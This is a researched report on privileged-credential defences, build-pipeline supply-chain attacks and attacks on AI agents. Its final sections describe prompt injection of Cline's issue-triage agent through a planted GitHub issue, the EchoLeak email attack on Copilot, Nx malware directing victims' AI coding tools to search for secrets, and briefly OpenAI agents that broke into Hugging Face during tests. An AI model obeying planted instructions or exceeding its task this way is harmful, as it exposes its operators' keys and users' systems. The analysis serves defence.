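### Separating powerful credentials from ordinary machines

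Administrative tiers address the mistake that cost Maersk so much. In Microsoft's model, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend, the top tier contains domain controllers, backup servers and the accounts that control them. A lower-tier laptop may use a domain controller's services, as it does whenever someone signs in, but no lower-tier account may manage a domain controller. Top-tier administrators also avoid exposing their credentials on lower-tier machines.

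If Maersk had followed this rule, a domain administrator would not have signed in to a server that ran tax software. A less powerful administrator might have made the inventory instead. The malware might then have stolen that person's credentials, but those credentials would have given access to a smaller part of the network. The agencies say that tiers make many known techniques much harder and some impossible. Attackers then have to use more complex and riskier methods, which defenders are more likely to notice.

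Separate workstations support the same rule. An administrator manages important systems on one computer and does everything else on another. Verus' *Front-line Data on Defending Against Ransomware* explains that the first computer has no email or web browsing, so an administrator who clicks on a malicious link does so on a machine without the powerful credentials. This would not have stopped the Ascension attack by itself, because the person who clicked was a contractor and the attackers got their authority by guessing a password, which doesn't require access to an administrator's computer.

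Both measures slow administrators down. In a small IT department, the same person may reset passwords, repair laptops and look after the domain controllers. That person would need a different account for each tier and a second computer. One of Hummer's interviewees said that many administrators used their privileged access everywhere, without separating it from their daily tasks. A company also has to find out which accounts control which systems before it can sort them into tiers. This can take a long time in an old directory. The agencies found that companies often overlook the hidden relationships among accounts that attackers use to gain control.

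Microsoft reported in 2022 that 93% of its ransomware investigations found insufficient controls on privileged access and on movement between machines. Among the affected organisations, 88% did not follow best practices for securing Active Directory and its cloud counterpart, and none used dedicated workstations to keep administrators' credentials properly separate, according to Tech Newsday's *Cyber hygiene is vital to survive today’s attacks, says Microsoft report*. These organisations had all been attacked, so the figures probably exaggerate how rare the defences were. They also can't be used to measure how much the defences help, because there is no comparison group of organisations that escaped attack.

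Cayosoft (2025), another security vendor, commissioned a broader survey of more than 1,000 IT and security professionals. It reported that 48% of organisations lacked proper processes for managing privileges and that only 17% effectively monitored sensitive changes to Active Directory.

### Longer passwords and shorter privileges

Managed service accounts use passwords that software sets and changes. Microsoft introduced the first version with Windows Server 2008 R2 and a version that several servers can share in 2012. Active Directory gives each of these shared accounts a 120-character password, which is practically impossible to guess, and changes it automatically. Engineers don't have to remember to replace the password or update every machine that uses it.

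More than a decade later, many companies still have ordinary service accounts, partly because some software can't use the managed kind. A service may run on a machine without Windows, or its developer may never have added full support. The agencies cite Microsoft's own System Center Configuration Manager as an example of software without full support. For these cases they recommend a unique, unpredictable password of at least 30 characters. It can also be hard to justify moving a working service to a managed account when the person who set it up has left.

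A managed account can have as much authority as the account it replaces. Microsoft advises administrators to check whether their managed accounts belong to privileged groups and to remove any that do from those groups. If a company skips this step, switching to a managed account makes the account harder to steal but doesn't limit the damage an attacker could do with it. An attacker who takes over the server where the service runs may still be able to use the account without knowing its password.

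Temporary privileges limit what an attacker can do with a credential once those privileges expire. Banks had worked at a payments company where nobody had permanent administrator rights. Employees who needed to change a system requested those rights and received them for a limited period. If Maersk had worked this way, the rights of the administrator who inventoried the tax server could have expired that evening, and the credentials the malware used the next day would have been far less powerful.

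Banks guessed that NotPetya would then have affected 400 to 500 machines instead of 55,000. Nobody can test this estimate, and NotPetya had other ways to spread. But his explanation is plausible, because Maersk had patched against one of those and NotPetya did so much of the damage with a single stolen credential.

Temporary privilege is difficult to introduce everywhere. Administrators have to wait for approval, even when a system fails at night, and whoever reviews the requests has to avoid approving them all out of habit. Service accounts are even harder to handle this way because nobody is there to request access each time a backup program runs at two in the morning. Engineers have to build a system that grants the rights on schedule and removes them afterwards. Two years after the attack, Banks said that Maersk had removed elevated privileges in many parts of the company and was "working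 towards zero".

### A target that stayed

Companies still need a system to check identities, and many still use Active Directory. Microsoft (2025) describes it as central to identity in large organisations and often attacked. Its importance makes it hard to replace, and would also make any replacement attractive to attackers. Moving identities to the cloud, for example, changes who runs the servers, but the company still depends on a central system that decides who may do what.

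Isolation leaves the domain controller with all its authority, so an attacker who reaches it gains as much as before. In the earlier formula, V stays the same, while p falls and C rises because fewer machines offer a route to the controller. Temporary privilege, by contrast, lowers the V of an administrator's credential for most of the day. A company that wants to limit both the chance and the size of a loss therefore needs more than one of these defences.

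There is less evidence for how well isolation works than that attackers kept trying, and it consists largely of expert judgement and accounts like Banks's. He also described how malware similar to NotPetya infected the computer of a Maersk employee in Russia in November 2018. By then the company had a system that automatically disconnected suspicious machines, and no other device was affected. He acknowledged that the two attacks were not identical, so we can't credit the new system with the whole difference between one computer and 55,000.

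Microsoft still lists tiered administration among the best safeguards against attacks, and now recommends it for software identities, including agents, as well as for people. Domain controllers are relatively easy to isolate because they don't need to open email or run code from strangers. Many agents are harder to isolate because they have to read what strangers write, as are build machines, which have to run code from elsewhere.

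## What happened to the machines that build software?

Suppose a company makes an app for booking train tickets. Whenever a programmer changes the code, which can happen 50 times a day, a CI runner fetches the new version, downloads the outside libraries the app relies on, builds the app and runs the tests. If the tests pass, the runner may also sign the app, send it to the app stores and update the company's servers.

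The runner that builds a company's app handles code from many people, including library authors the company has never met. It also needs secrets, such as the key that signs the app and the credentials for the servers. Customers install whatever the runner produces because they trust the company.

Many programmers keep their code on GitHub, a website that also lets them build software using ready-made steps called actions, which other people often write. One action might list changed files, and another might scan the code for security flaws. According to CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer*, the machine that runs these actions, called a runner, executes whatever code they contain, with full access to the runner's secrets and network. An action that needs only a list of file names may therefore also be able to reach the key used to sign the software.

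### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and governments use to monitor their networks. In October 2019, attackers tested whether they could add code to Orion while the company's build system assembled it. They had already been inside SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months, according to SolarWinds. They later added malware to the versions released between March and June 2020. They did not change the stored source code, so a programmer reviewing it would not have found the malware.

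The security company FireEye told SolarWinds about the malware on 12 December 2020, according to the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. That was about nine months after the first tampered release. In a joint statement with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2021) said the attackers were probably Russian and were gathering intelligence.

Up to 18,000 customers downloaded a tampered version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where the malware could not contact the attackers. The attackers ignored most of the rest. SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, but Vumetric's *SolarWinds Shares More Information on Cyberattack Impact, Initial Access Vector* (2021) reports a similar US government count of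 roughly 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

The SolarWinds attackers avoided the laborious search for victims that Herley described. One build system gave them a possible way into thousands of networks, and they could then choose among them.

### Codecov and CircleCI

The next two attackers wanted the secrets that customers used to build software. Codecov makes a tool that measures how much of a program's code its tests run, and customers ran it inside their CI runners. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) explains that an attacker found a key in software the company had published and used it to alter the tool. The altered version collected secrets from customers' runners.

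The tampering began on 31 January 2021. Codecov learned of it on 1 April, after a customer found that the tool's checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, didn't match the published one. Codecov notified affected customers on 15 April, according to CISA's *Codecov Releases Security Update* (2021).

Investigators told Reuters that the attackers had used the tool to get into hundreds of customers' networks (Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021)). One affected customer was HashiCorp, which makes software for managing servers. The attack exposed the key that HashiCorp used to prove that its downloads were genuine. The company found no sign that anyone had misused the key, but still had to revoke it, re-sign most of its existing releases and update products that relied on it (HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021)).

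CircleCI runs builds for other companies and stores the secrets those builds need. It had more than a million users, according to SiliconANGLE's *DevOps platform CircleCI warns users about security breach* (2023). On 16 December 2022, malware infected the laptop of a CircleCI engineer whose regular duties included creating access tokens for the company's live systems. The malware stole a session in which the engineer had already passed a two-factor check, so the attackers didn't need to pass it themselves. Six days later they copied customers' encrypted secrets, along with the encryption keys.

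CircleCI (2023) learned of the problem on 29 December, when a customer reported suspicious activity, and warned all its customers on 4 January. By the time it published its report, fewer than five customers had reported unauthorised access to their other systems. CircleCI acknowledged that it could not see whether attackers had used the stolen keys elsewhere, so the true number may be higher.

Every customer with stored secrets had to assume that the attackers had them, which created work that a count of hacked customers leaves out. Repairs at Britain's Ministry of Justice took more than 673 hours, or about 28 days (Ministry of Justice, *Incident on 2023-01-05*, 2023). HashiCorp replaced every secret it had stored in CircleCI or connected to it, including several signing keys, and also found no misuse (HashiCorp, *HCSEC-2023-01*, 2023).

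### From 23,000 repositories to 218

In March 2025, attackers tampered with tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that lists changed files. More than 23,000 repositories used it. The altered action copied secrets from build machines into build logs, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

Endor Labs, a security company, found 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. Only 614 of them ran the relevant workflow during the attack, and 218 leaked secrets, according to Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories*. Those 218 are about 1% of the number in the early headlines. A leaked secret does harm only if an attacker collects it and uses it before it expires.

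The attackers seem to have started with a more valuable target. Gil, Hahami and colleagues found in *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* that the first attack was aimed at an open-source project run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The attackers got neither usable Coinbase secrets nor the ability to publish the project's software. Gil and colleagues believe that the same attackers then turned to everyone who used tj-actions. If so, the attackers tried both of Herley's kinds of attack, first the targeted one and then the mass one.

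Researchers noticed the tampering on 14 March, within four days of its start. But Gil and colleagues traced the wider attack through two other open-source projects, back to November 2024. Each project's credentials had helped the attackers reach the next.

### Trivy

The best-documented attack on a build tool in 2026 involved Trivy, a free program that scans software for security flaws. According to StepSecurity (2026), an autonomous bot called hackerbot-claw stole an access token from the project on 28 February through a workflow that outside contributions could trigger. The token let the bot act with the project's own authority.

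Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. The replacement took several days, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), an entry in a public database of security flaws. During that time, an attacker with a token that still worked could have used it to steal the new credentials.

On 19 March, an attacker used the remaining access to replace 76 of the 77 versions of Trivy's GitHub action with code that stole credentials. The attacker also used a service account called aqua-bot to make the project's release system publish a malicious version of the scanner. The altered action stole credentials before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

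Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the attack was discovered and contained just under three hours after it began. However, the containment was incomplete. The altered action remained available for a total of about 12 hours, according to GCVE's *GHSA-69FQ-XP46-6X23* (2026), and on 22 March the attacker returned and published two more malicious versions of Trivy.

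The European Commission was using a compromised version of Trivy when attackers obtained a key to one of its cloud accounts on 19 March. The key gave them control over other accounts, and the Commission's security staff received their first alerts five days later. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, attributes the theft of the key to the compromised Trivy and says that data from at least 29 other EU bodies may have been affected. The evidence for the link to Trivy is circumstantial but strong, since the dates match and the attackers went after the same kind of credentials in both cases (Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026)).

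Nobody has a reliable count of the other victims. According to daily.dev, StepSecurity examined 767 public repositories and confirmed that 45 had run compromised code and that five of those had exposed longer-term secrets, such as cloud keys. Minimus' *Trivy v0.69.4 Software Supply Chain Attack* (2026) estimates, without citing a source, that at least 1,000 business environments were affected. The campaign also spread to other tools. Microsoft (2026) lists Checkmarx's KICS, another security scanner; LiteLLM, which connects software to AI models; and, by late April, a programmers' version of the password manager Bitwarden.

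### Faster discovery, louder attacks

| Incident | What the attackers reached | Exposed | Known or reported harm | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | The company's software updates | Up to 18,000 customers | About 100 companies and nine US agencies hacked | About nine months from the first tampered release |
| Codecov | Secrets in customers' runners | Customers who ran the altered tool | Hundreds of networks entered | 60 days |
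| CircleCI | Secrets stored for customers | Customers with stored secrets | Fewer than five reported misuse | 13 days |
| tj-actions | Secrets in users' runners | About 23,000 repositories | 218 leaked secrets, misuse unknown | Four days or less |
| Trivy | Secrets in users' runners and Trivy's own releases | No reliable total | European Commission and others breached | About three hours |

Outsiders discovered the first four attacks. Discovery also became much faster, but better defences don't fully explain this, because the attacks differed. The SolarWinds attackers were spies who stayed hidden by ignoring most of their possible victims. The Trivy attacker changed dozens of versions at once, which was bound to attract attention, but the attack still lasted long enough to expose the Commission's key.

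Discovering an attack quickly reduces the number of victims. A repository that ran Trivy's action once a day, at a random hour, had about an even chance of missing the 12-hour attack. If the attack had lasted three hours, the chance of missing it would have been seven in eight. A project that built its software every hour would have run the malicious code in either case.

### Keys that expire

In June 2023 the US National Security Agency and CISA advised organisations to minimise long-term credentials in their build systems. CircleCI had given its customers similar advice that January. A build machine can prove to a cloud provider which job it is running and receive a key that soon expires. The company then has no permanent cloud key to store, so a thief who copies its stored secrets can't use them to get into the cloud account.

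Most of the secrets leaked in the tj-actions attack were temporary GitHub tokens. In Raywood's *Breached GitHub Data May Only be Short-Lived Access Tokens*, Henrik Plate of Endor Labs explained that such a token expires when the workflow finishes, so an attacker would have to use it before then. Endor Labs had not seen anyone do so. SC Media's *GitHub Action supply chain attack less impactful than thought* gives the tokens a lifetime of 24 hours, which would leave an attacker more time. Either way, the more dangerous leaks were the cloud and publishing keys that some projects still kept. In a 2025 alert about the attack, CISA told affected organisations to replace all exposed secrets immediately.

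Temporary keys keep automation useful because the runner requests them without anyone's help. The main drawback is the work of setting them up, and some services don't accept them. A temporary key also has the same authority as a permanent one until it expires, so malicious code that runs during a build can use it within seconds.

CircleCI promised to make its own permissions more temporary too, "severely restricting the target value of any tokens" that a similar attack might yield. In the earlier formula, this lowers V without changing p.

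### Disposable runners

A disposable runner is a build machine that the provider deletes after one job, along with anything left on it, including malware and forgotten credentials. If a company keeps one machine for all its builds, an intruder can find more on it and remain there between jobs.

On runners that companies maintained themselves, the Trivy malware searched more than 50 places where people tend to leave credentials, while on GitHub's own runners it took the secrets that GitHub had supplied for the job. The malicious scanner also tried to install itself permanently on programmers' computers but not on GitHub's runners, presumably because those runners are disposable and would soon be gone.

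Starting with an empty machine can make builds slower, since the machine has to download the same libraries every time. Otherwise programmers hardly notice the difference. But a disposable runner doesn't protect the secrets of the job it is running, and the malicious code in both the tj-actions and Trivy attacks targeted those secrets.

### Fixed versions

Programmers usually refer to an action by a version label, and whoever controls the action can move that label to different code. Altered versions of tj-actions and Trivy's action reached users who had changed nothing this way. A programmer can instead "pin" the action to the fingerprint of one exact copy, and any change to the code would change the fingerprint. Some users of tj-actions had done this and avoided the attack.

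Pinned software can go out of date and miss security fixes. Tools such as Dependabot solve part of this problem by automatically proposing updates to the pins, as the Eclipse Foundation's *[Eclipse iceoryx] Security Breach in tj-actions/changed-files GitHub Action* explains. But if a programmer approves an update to a malicious version, the pin keeps that version in place. Waiting a few days before accepting updates would have kept out the malicious Trivy releases, but it also delays urgent fixes. It would not have kept out SolarWinds' updates, because nobody recognised them as malicious for months.

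A pinned action can also call a second action that isn't pinned, and few programmers will check a long chain of these calls by hand. According to SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed*, more than 3,000 actions directly used one of the tools in the tj-actions attack, and the total was nearly 160,000 with indirect users counted to the third level.

The Trivy attack came a year after tj-actions and also relied on movable labels, so the advice to pin had evidently not reached everyone. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, responded more bluntly. Only a few of its projects used Trivy's action, but it decided to disable all the actions it had previously allowed from "verified" creators, according to its *Initial Report on Trivy Security Incident* (2026). This removed a category of risk, but also removed steps that other projects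 may have relied on.

### Signed build records

A signature shows that a file came from whoever holds a particular key. A signed build record also identifies the source code and build system that produced the file. Software can check both automatically before installing anything, so the checks slow users down very little.

Checksums and signatures work well when an attacker replaces a finished file, as happened at Codecov. The company had offered a checksum all along but hadn't properly explained how to use it. One customer checked it and exposed the attack. Codecov later released a new, signed version of the tool.

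Signatures offer much less protection when the attacker controls the build. A signed record of a tampered Orion release could have accurately named the source code and SolarWinds' build system. The same is true of the malicious Trivy release, which came from the project's own release system. Aqua plans to add build records to future releases, but they will help only if an attacker can't start the release system with a stolen service account. As HashiCorp discovered, a signing key kept in a runner is exposed to every tool that runs there.

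SolarWinds chose a more expensive remedy. It now builds its software in three separate environments with different credentials and compares the results, so an attacker would have to tamper with all three in the same way to avoid detection. The comparison would not catch malicious source code, because all three environments would build the same code.

### Keeping outside code away from the keys

The first Trivy theft was possible because a workflow that strangers could trigger had access to a powerful token. Projects can prevent this by testing outside contributions on a runner without secrets and keeping the publishing key on a second runner, which handles only code that a maintainer has approved. Tests still run automatically, but contributors have to wait for that approval before the project can publish their work.

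Aqua separated its commercial products from the free version of Trivy. The commercial version has its own build system, secrets and signing keys, and Aqua adds new code from the free project only after a delay and a security review. Customers get new features later as a result, but the malicious release never entered the commercial product, and Aqua reports no sign that the attack affected it.

The tools didn't need most of the authority that attackers gained through them. Trivy needs to read code to find flaws in it, but it doesn't need a key to the European Commission's cloud accounts. Codecov's tool didn't need HashiCorp's signing key. Both could reach such secrets because running every step in the same place was convenient. A company can move the scanner to a job without those secrets and still get the same scan.

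The job that publishes the software is harder to change because it needs permission to publish and usually has to run some outside code. A company can limit that code to a few pinned tools and give the job a key that expires within minutes, but an attacker who gets into the job while the key is valid can still send a malicious update to every customer.

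## Have attackers gone after AI agents for their powers?

Reports of attacks on AI agents include both crimes and researchers' demonstrations. A demonstration shows that an attack can work, at least under the researcher's conditions. A real attack is much better evidence of what attackers choose, because it also shows that someone thought it was worth the effort.

Some attackers stole credentials that an agent relied on, and others steered an agent's decisions. Still others wanted the model's skill and had little use for the agent's permissions.

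### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, helps companies find and talk to potential customers. Companies can connect Drift to Salesforce, a service where they keep their sales and support records. The connection uses a token that lets Drift access a company's records without anyone typing a password.

In August 2025, thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. According to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*, one token stolen from Salesloft gave the thieves access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift. They then used a program to automate the copying.

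Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the thefts might have affected, while Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Both statements could be true, since some of the 700 may not have been affected, and 700 may be a small share of Salesforce's customers.

The thieves searched the copied records for more credentials, including passwords and keys to cloud accounts. A support record might contain a password that a customer pasted in while asking for help. Larsen and colleagues judged that the thefts were mainly meant to collect credentials. If so, the thieves valued Drift's access partly as a way into other systems. When CyberScoop published its article, Google's incident responders had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials, so it is unclear how much the thieves gained.

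Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, and the thefts stopped. Eight days later, Google announced that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift, so the thieves could not use them to open other accounts at those companies. Least privilege is meant to provide this kind of limit.

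The thieves didn't need to interact with Drift's model, so an ordinary contact form with the same tokens would have been just as useful to them. One of Google's investigators called the activity "broad and opportunistic" and said it seemed to take advantage of any organisation that used the connection. The attack therefore resembles the one on CircleCI, another supplier that held keys for many customers.

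The Drift breach is good evidence that attackers want the authority companies give to agents, but weak evidence that they look for agents in particular. The thieves may have cared only that Salesloft held many valuable tokens in one place.

### An agent that sorted bug reports

The best-known case of steering involves Cline, an AI tool for writing code. Users report problems by opening "issues" on Cline's public GitHub page. On 21 December 2025, the company added an agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude, to read and respond to each new issue.

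Anyone with a GitHub account could give the agent text to read by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands on its CI runner. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) described this combination as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the machine.

The agent's other permissions were narrow. It could read Cline's code but not change it, and it had no key for publishing new versions. A separate job that released test versions every night did have such keys, and Cline had not fully isolated it from the agent's job. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore reach the release job and steal its keys, and so do much more damage than the agent's own permissions would suggest.

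The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw within days. In *Clinejection* (2026), he explains that anyone with the keys for the nightly test versions could also publish the versions ordinary users installed. Khan tested the first step of the attack on a copy of Cline's project, without touching Cline's own systems, and the agent followed the planted instructions in every attempt.

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times, but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its keys. But Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, a public library from which programmers install software, and left the exposed one working.

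The next day, an anonymous sender told Khan that Cline's credentials were still valid and claimed to have them. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had replaced everything and that its audit had found no unauthorised releases. That finding was correct, but the audit couldn't show who had copies of the keys.

On 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. The security company StepSecurity detected it within 14 minutes, but it stayed available for about eight hours, according to dates in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reported that StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads.

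The database also lists about 90,000 downloads of the tool in a typical week, or nearly 4,300 every eight hours. The unauthorised version therefore seems to have reached people and machines that were installing Cline anyway. Some of the 4,000 downloads may have come from automated systems, so the number of people who installed it may be lower.

The unauthorised version installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Cline judged OpenClaw legitimate and non-malicious, and found that the rest of the release matched the previous version. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs also considered the impact low, partly because installing OpenClaw did not start its background service. Whoever published the release could have used the same token to deliver malware to the same machines, so the low impact owed more to that person's choice than to Cline's defences.

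### Did the agent give away the token?

Cline has established that an outsider used an exposed token to publish the release, and that a flaw in its agent could have let an attacker obtain that token. It is less certain that the outsider got the token this way. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen, and the AI Incident Database says only that the actor "reportedly" exploited the agent.

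The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. Khan found signs that somebody had tampered with Cline's nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February. He called the agent the most obvious way in, but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. He only presumed that the same person later published the unauthorised version.

Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, is more confident. Bargury used public archives and an AI investigation tool to recover a deleted issue from 28 January that contained planted instructions for the agent. The issue was almost two weeks older than Khan's article, but its text closely followed tests Khan had left visible in a public copy of the project. Bargury concluded that whoever wrote the issue had found those tests, used the agent to steal the token and later published the release.

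Bargury also thinks this person was probably a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws to report them or collect a reward. The harmless release fits that reading. So does the account's attempt the day before to exploit a different weakness in a test project that another company, New Relic, had set up for bug hunters. That weakness did not involve an AI agent.

If Bargury is right, the intruder was looking for badly protected build systems, and Cline's agent happened to offer a way into one. This would still be a real intrusion, since Cline had not authorised it and thousands of machines received unwanted software, but we could learn little from it about whether criminals prefer agents to other targets. It does show that an agent with modest permissions can be valuable to an attacker because of the systems it runs alongside.

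In 2025, researchers demonstrated the same kind of attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The attack, called EchoLeak, used an email to make Copilot disclose information it had permission to read. Microsoft fixed the flaw. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists EchoLeak among the officially catalogued vulnerabilities in agents. A catalogue entry records that a flaw existed, but doesn't by itself mean that anyone suffered a loss.

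### Malware that borrowed its victims' AI tools

Nx, a program that helps developers build software, had 4.6 million downloads a week in August 2025, according to Gooding, Brown and van der Zee (2025) in *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools*. On 26 August, attackers published malicious versions that stole passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets from developers' computers. Kurmi (2025) reports in *s1ngularity* that these versions stayed available for just over five hours.

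The malware also checked whether the victim had an AI coding tool from Anthropic, Google or Amazon. If it found one, it instructed the tool to search the victim's files for anything worth stealing. Kurmi, of StepSecurity, called this the first documented case of its kind, while Gooding and colleagues, at the security company Socket, called it one of the first.

In its own monitoring, Wiz, which also sells security products, saw these AI searches succeed in hundreds of cases. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the attackers stole thousands of developers' credentials in all. The two figures count different things, so they don't show how many of the credentials the AI tools found.

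The AI tools probably gave the attackers little extra authority. The malware was already running on the developer's computer, where it could open most of the files the developer could. The tools added a capability, a ready-made way to search unfamiliar files. Okta compares this to "living off the land", an older practice in which intruders use trusted programs already on a victim's machine.

Wiz also found that the AI providers' safeguards sometimes stopped the searches. The safeguards could help here because these attackers, unlike the Drift thieves, needed the model to follow their instructions.

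Other thieves want access to the model itself. A thief with a stolen key to a paid AI service can run the model and leave the key's owner with the bill, a crime that security researchers call LLMjacking. The key does not give the thief authority over the owner's email or bank account.

Cline's agent had one of these keys, which gave access to Anthropic's models. According to Khan, it was the only secret directly exposed to the agent, but he thought the real risk lay in the publishing keys that an attacker could reach from there. Those keys would let an attacker publish Cline's software, an ability that can't be bought the way most people can buy access to Claude.

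| Case | Type | What the attacker used | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Real attack | Stolen tokens | Data theft that may have affected more than 700 organisations |
| Nx, August 2025 | Real attack | Malware, and the victims' own AI tools | Thousands of stolen credentials |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Demonstration | An agent's decisions | Microsoft fixed the flaw |
| Cline flaw, January 2026 | Demonstration on a copy | An agent's decisions | Cline removed the agent in February |
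| Cline release, February 2026 | Real attack | A stolen token, probably obtained by steering the agent | About 4,000 downloads of harmless but unwanted software |

### How most breaches begin

A few striking cases can make a rare kind of attack look common. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a broader picture, covering more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, with data from October 2024 to November 2025. Excluding accidents and insider misuse, 31% of breaches began when attackers exploited a software vulnerability, up from 20% the year before. Another 13% began with credential abuse, previously the most common starting point.

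Part of the fall in credential abuse comes from Verizon now counting pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker invents a story to talk someone into helping. Under the previous year's method, credential abuse would have been 16%, still well below the earlier 22%, according to the full report, the *2026 DBIR*.

What attackers did after getting in also matters more here than how they got in. Verizon found credential abuse at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other method it compared this way. This fits what happened at Ascension, where the attackers got in through a laptop and then looked for an account with more authority.

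We can't tell from these figures how often attackers targeted agents, because the categories don't separate agents from other software. A theft like the one at Drift would presumably count as credential abuse whether the token belonged to an AI agent or a calendar app. It might also be one of the 48% of breaches that involved a third party, such as a supplier.

The data also end in November 2025, before Cline installed its agent. Insurance Journal's *Hackers are still trying to trick people to exploit an organization’s systems* (2026) reports that Verizon found attackers mostly used AI to automate techniques that defenders already knew how to detect, but that Verizon added this assessment "might be obsolete" by publication. Models have since become much better at finding and exploiting flaws, so last year's breach figures are a poor guide to what attackers will do next.

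### Machine accounts and the price of authority

Agents usually work through service accounts or other credentials that belong to software, so attacks on those accounts may be a useful comparison. The *2026 DBIR* reports that red teams, the ethical hackers whom companies allow to test their defences, often went after service accounts with weak passwords and poor settings.

Copying credentials from a Windows computer's memory was one of the most common techniques in the real incidents that Verizon could analyse in similar detail, appearing in 20% of them. Red teams used it less, probably because many of their tests start with access to a machine inside the company. Red teams' choice of techniques is therefore an unreliable guide to what criminals do.

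Rework's *AI Agents Now Have More System Access Than Your Employees* (2026) reports Verizon's forecast that service accounts and machine identities are the assets attackers are most likely to exploit as they adopt more agentic methods. The article then presents this as what attackers are "already doing", which Verizon's counts of how breaches start do not establish.

A survey by the security company Sophos offers some support for the concern. Weak management of machine identities, such as keys left in code and abandoned service accounts, was a reported cause of 40.6% of identity breaches, just behind human error at 42.7%, according to ASIS International (2026). The causes overlap, since the percentages for all of them add up to far more than 100. Sophos sells products that address the problem, and respondents may not always know how an intruder got in.

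Criminal markets provide more direct evidence that authority has value, because buyers there pay for it. Brokers who break into companies sell access to an ordinary account for around $700 and to an administrator's account for around $1,300, according to Verizon figures reported by the security company SpyCloud (2026). Buyers pay more for an administrator's account because it saves them the work of gaining administrator rights later.

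The $600 difference seems small, given how much more an administrator can do. One possible reason is that many companies make it easy to get from an ordinary account to a powerful one, which gives attackers less reason to pay extra for the powerful one. In 16% of the organisations that the *2026 DBIR* assessed for this risk, an attacker with low-level access had at least about an 80% chance of taking over an important administrator account or system.

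These prices are for access to companies' networks, not to AI agents. But the comparison suggests that attackers may have little extra interest in an agent with broad permissions if any stolen laptop at the company gives access to the same systems. If the company has carefully separated its administrators' accounts, the agent might be the easiest way to reach those systems.

### Few incidents or many?

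Pustozerova and colleagues write in a September 2026 paper that there is extensive research on AI security but "relatively few documented operational incidents". They say this is because attackers prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, credential theft and attacks on software suppliers. If they are right, attackers usually have better options than a sophisticated attack on an AI model, as the expected-gain model would predict when such attacks are expensive or unreliable.

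This evidence has two limitations. The paper cites studies from 2023 and 2024, before the attacks on Drift, Nx and Cline. The methods that attackers preferred can also give them an agent's powers. The Drift thieves used stolen credentials, and the Nx attackers tampered with software that developers trusted. Clever attacks on models could therefore be rare even if attackers often go after the permissions that agents hold.

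The same paper also says that attackers increasingly target agents and that AI incidents are becoming more frequent. Its chart of incidents draws on an OECD monitor that tracks hazards as well as actual harm. The incident count can rise because more things are going wrong, more agents are in use, or journalists are paying more attention. To find out whether each agent is becoming more likely to be attacked, researchers would need to divide the number of attacks by the number of agents in use.

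Counts of prompt injection attempts also don't measure how many agents followed the instructions or what the attackers gained. If one person hides the same instruction on 10,000 web pages and every agent that reads them ignores it, a security company could truthfully report 10,000 attempts, even though there was one attacker and no victim. The count is still evidence that somebody is trying, which matters because attempts are easy to repeat. But a company that sells protection has a reason to publish the largest number.

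Wiz's count of hundreds of successful searches in the Nx attack is more informative because it measures results. But it is vendor data from a single campaign, and the attackers already had access to the victims' computers, so it is little help in estimating how often a stranger's email or web page steers an agent in real use.

Even real attacks are hard to count. Drift could be one incident or more than 700, depending on whether the researcher counts campaigns or victims. The AI Incident Database treats the Cline release as a single incident, although people and machines downloaded it thousands of times.

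A general count of AI incidents also includes cases where the AI was the intruder, not the target. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that while trying to complete cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained access to credentials for its live systems.

### Attacks that nobody reports

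Many attacks never become public. Verizon says that a "culture of secrecy" still surrounds breaches, and that what it can see in each region depends partly on local disclosure laws. A company may have to tell customers if it loses their personal data, but it may be free to keep quiet if an attacker gets its AI purchasing agent to choose a more expensive supplier.

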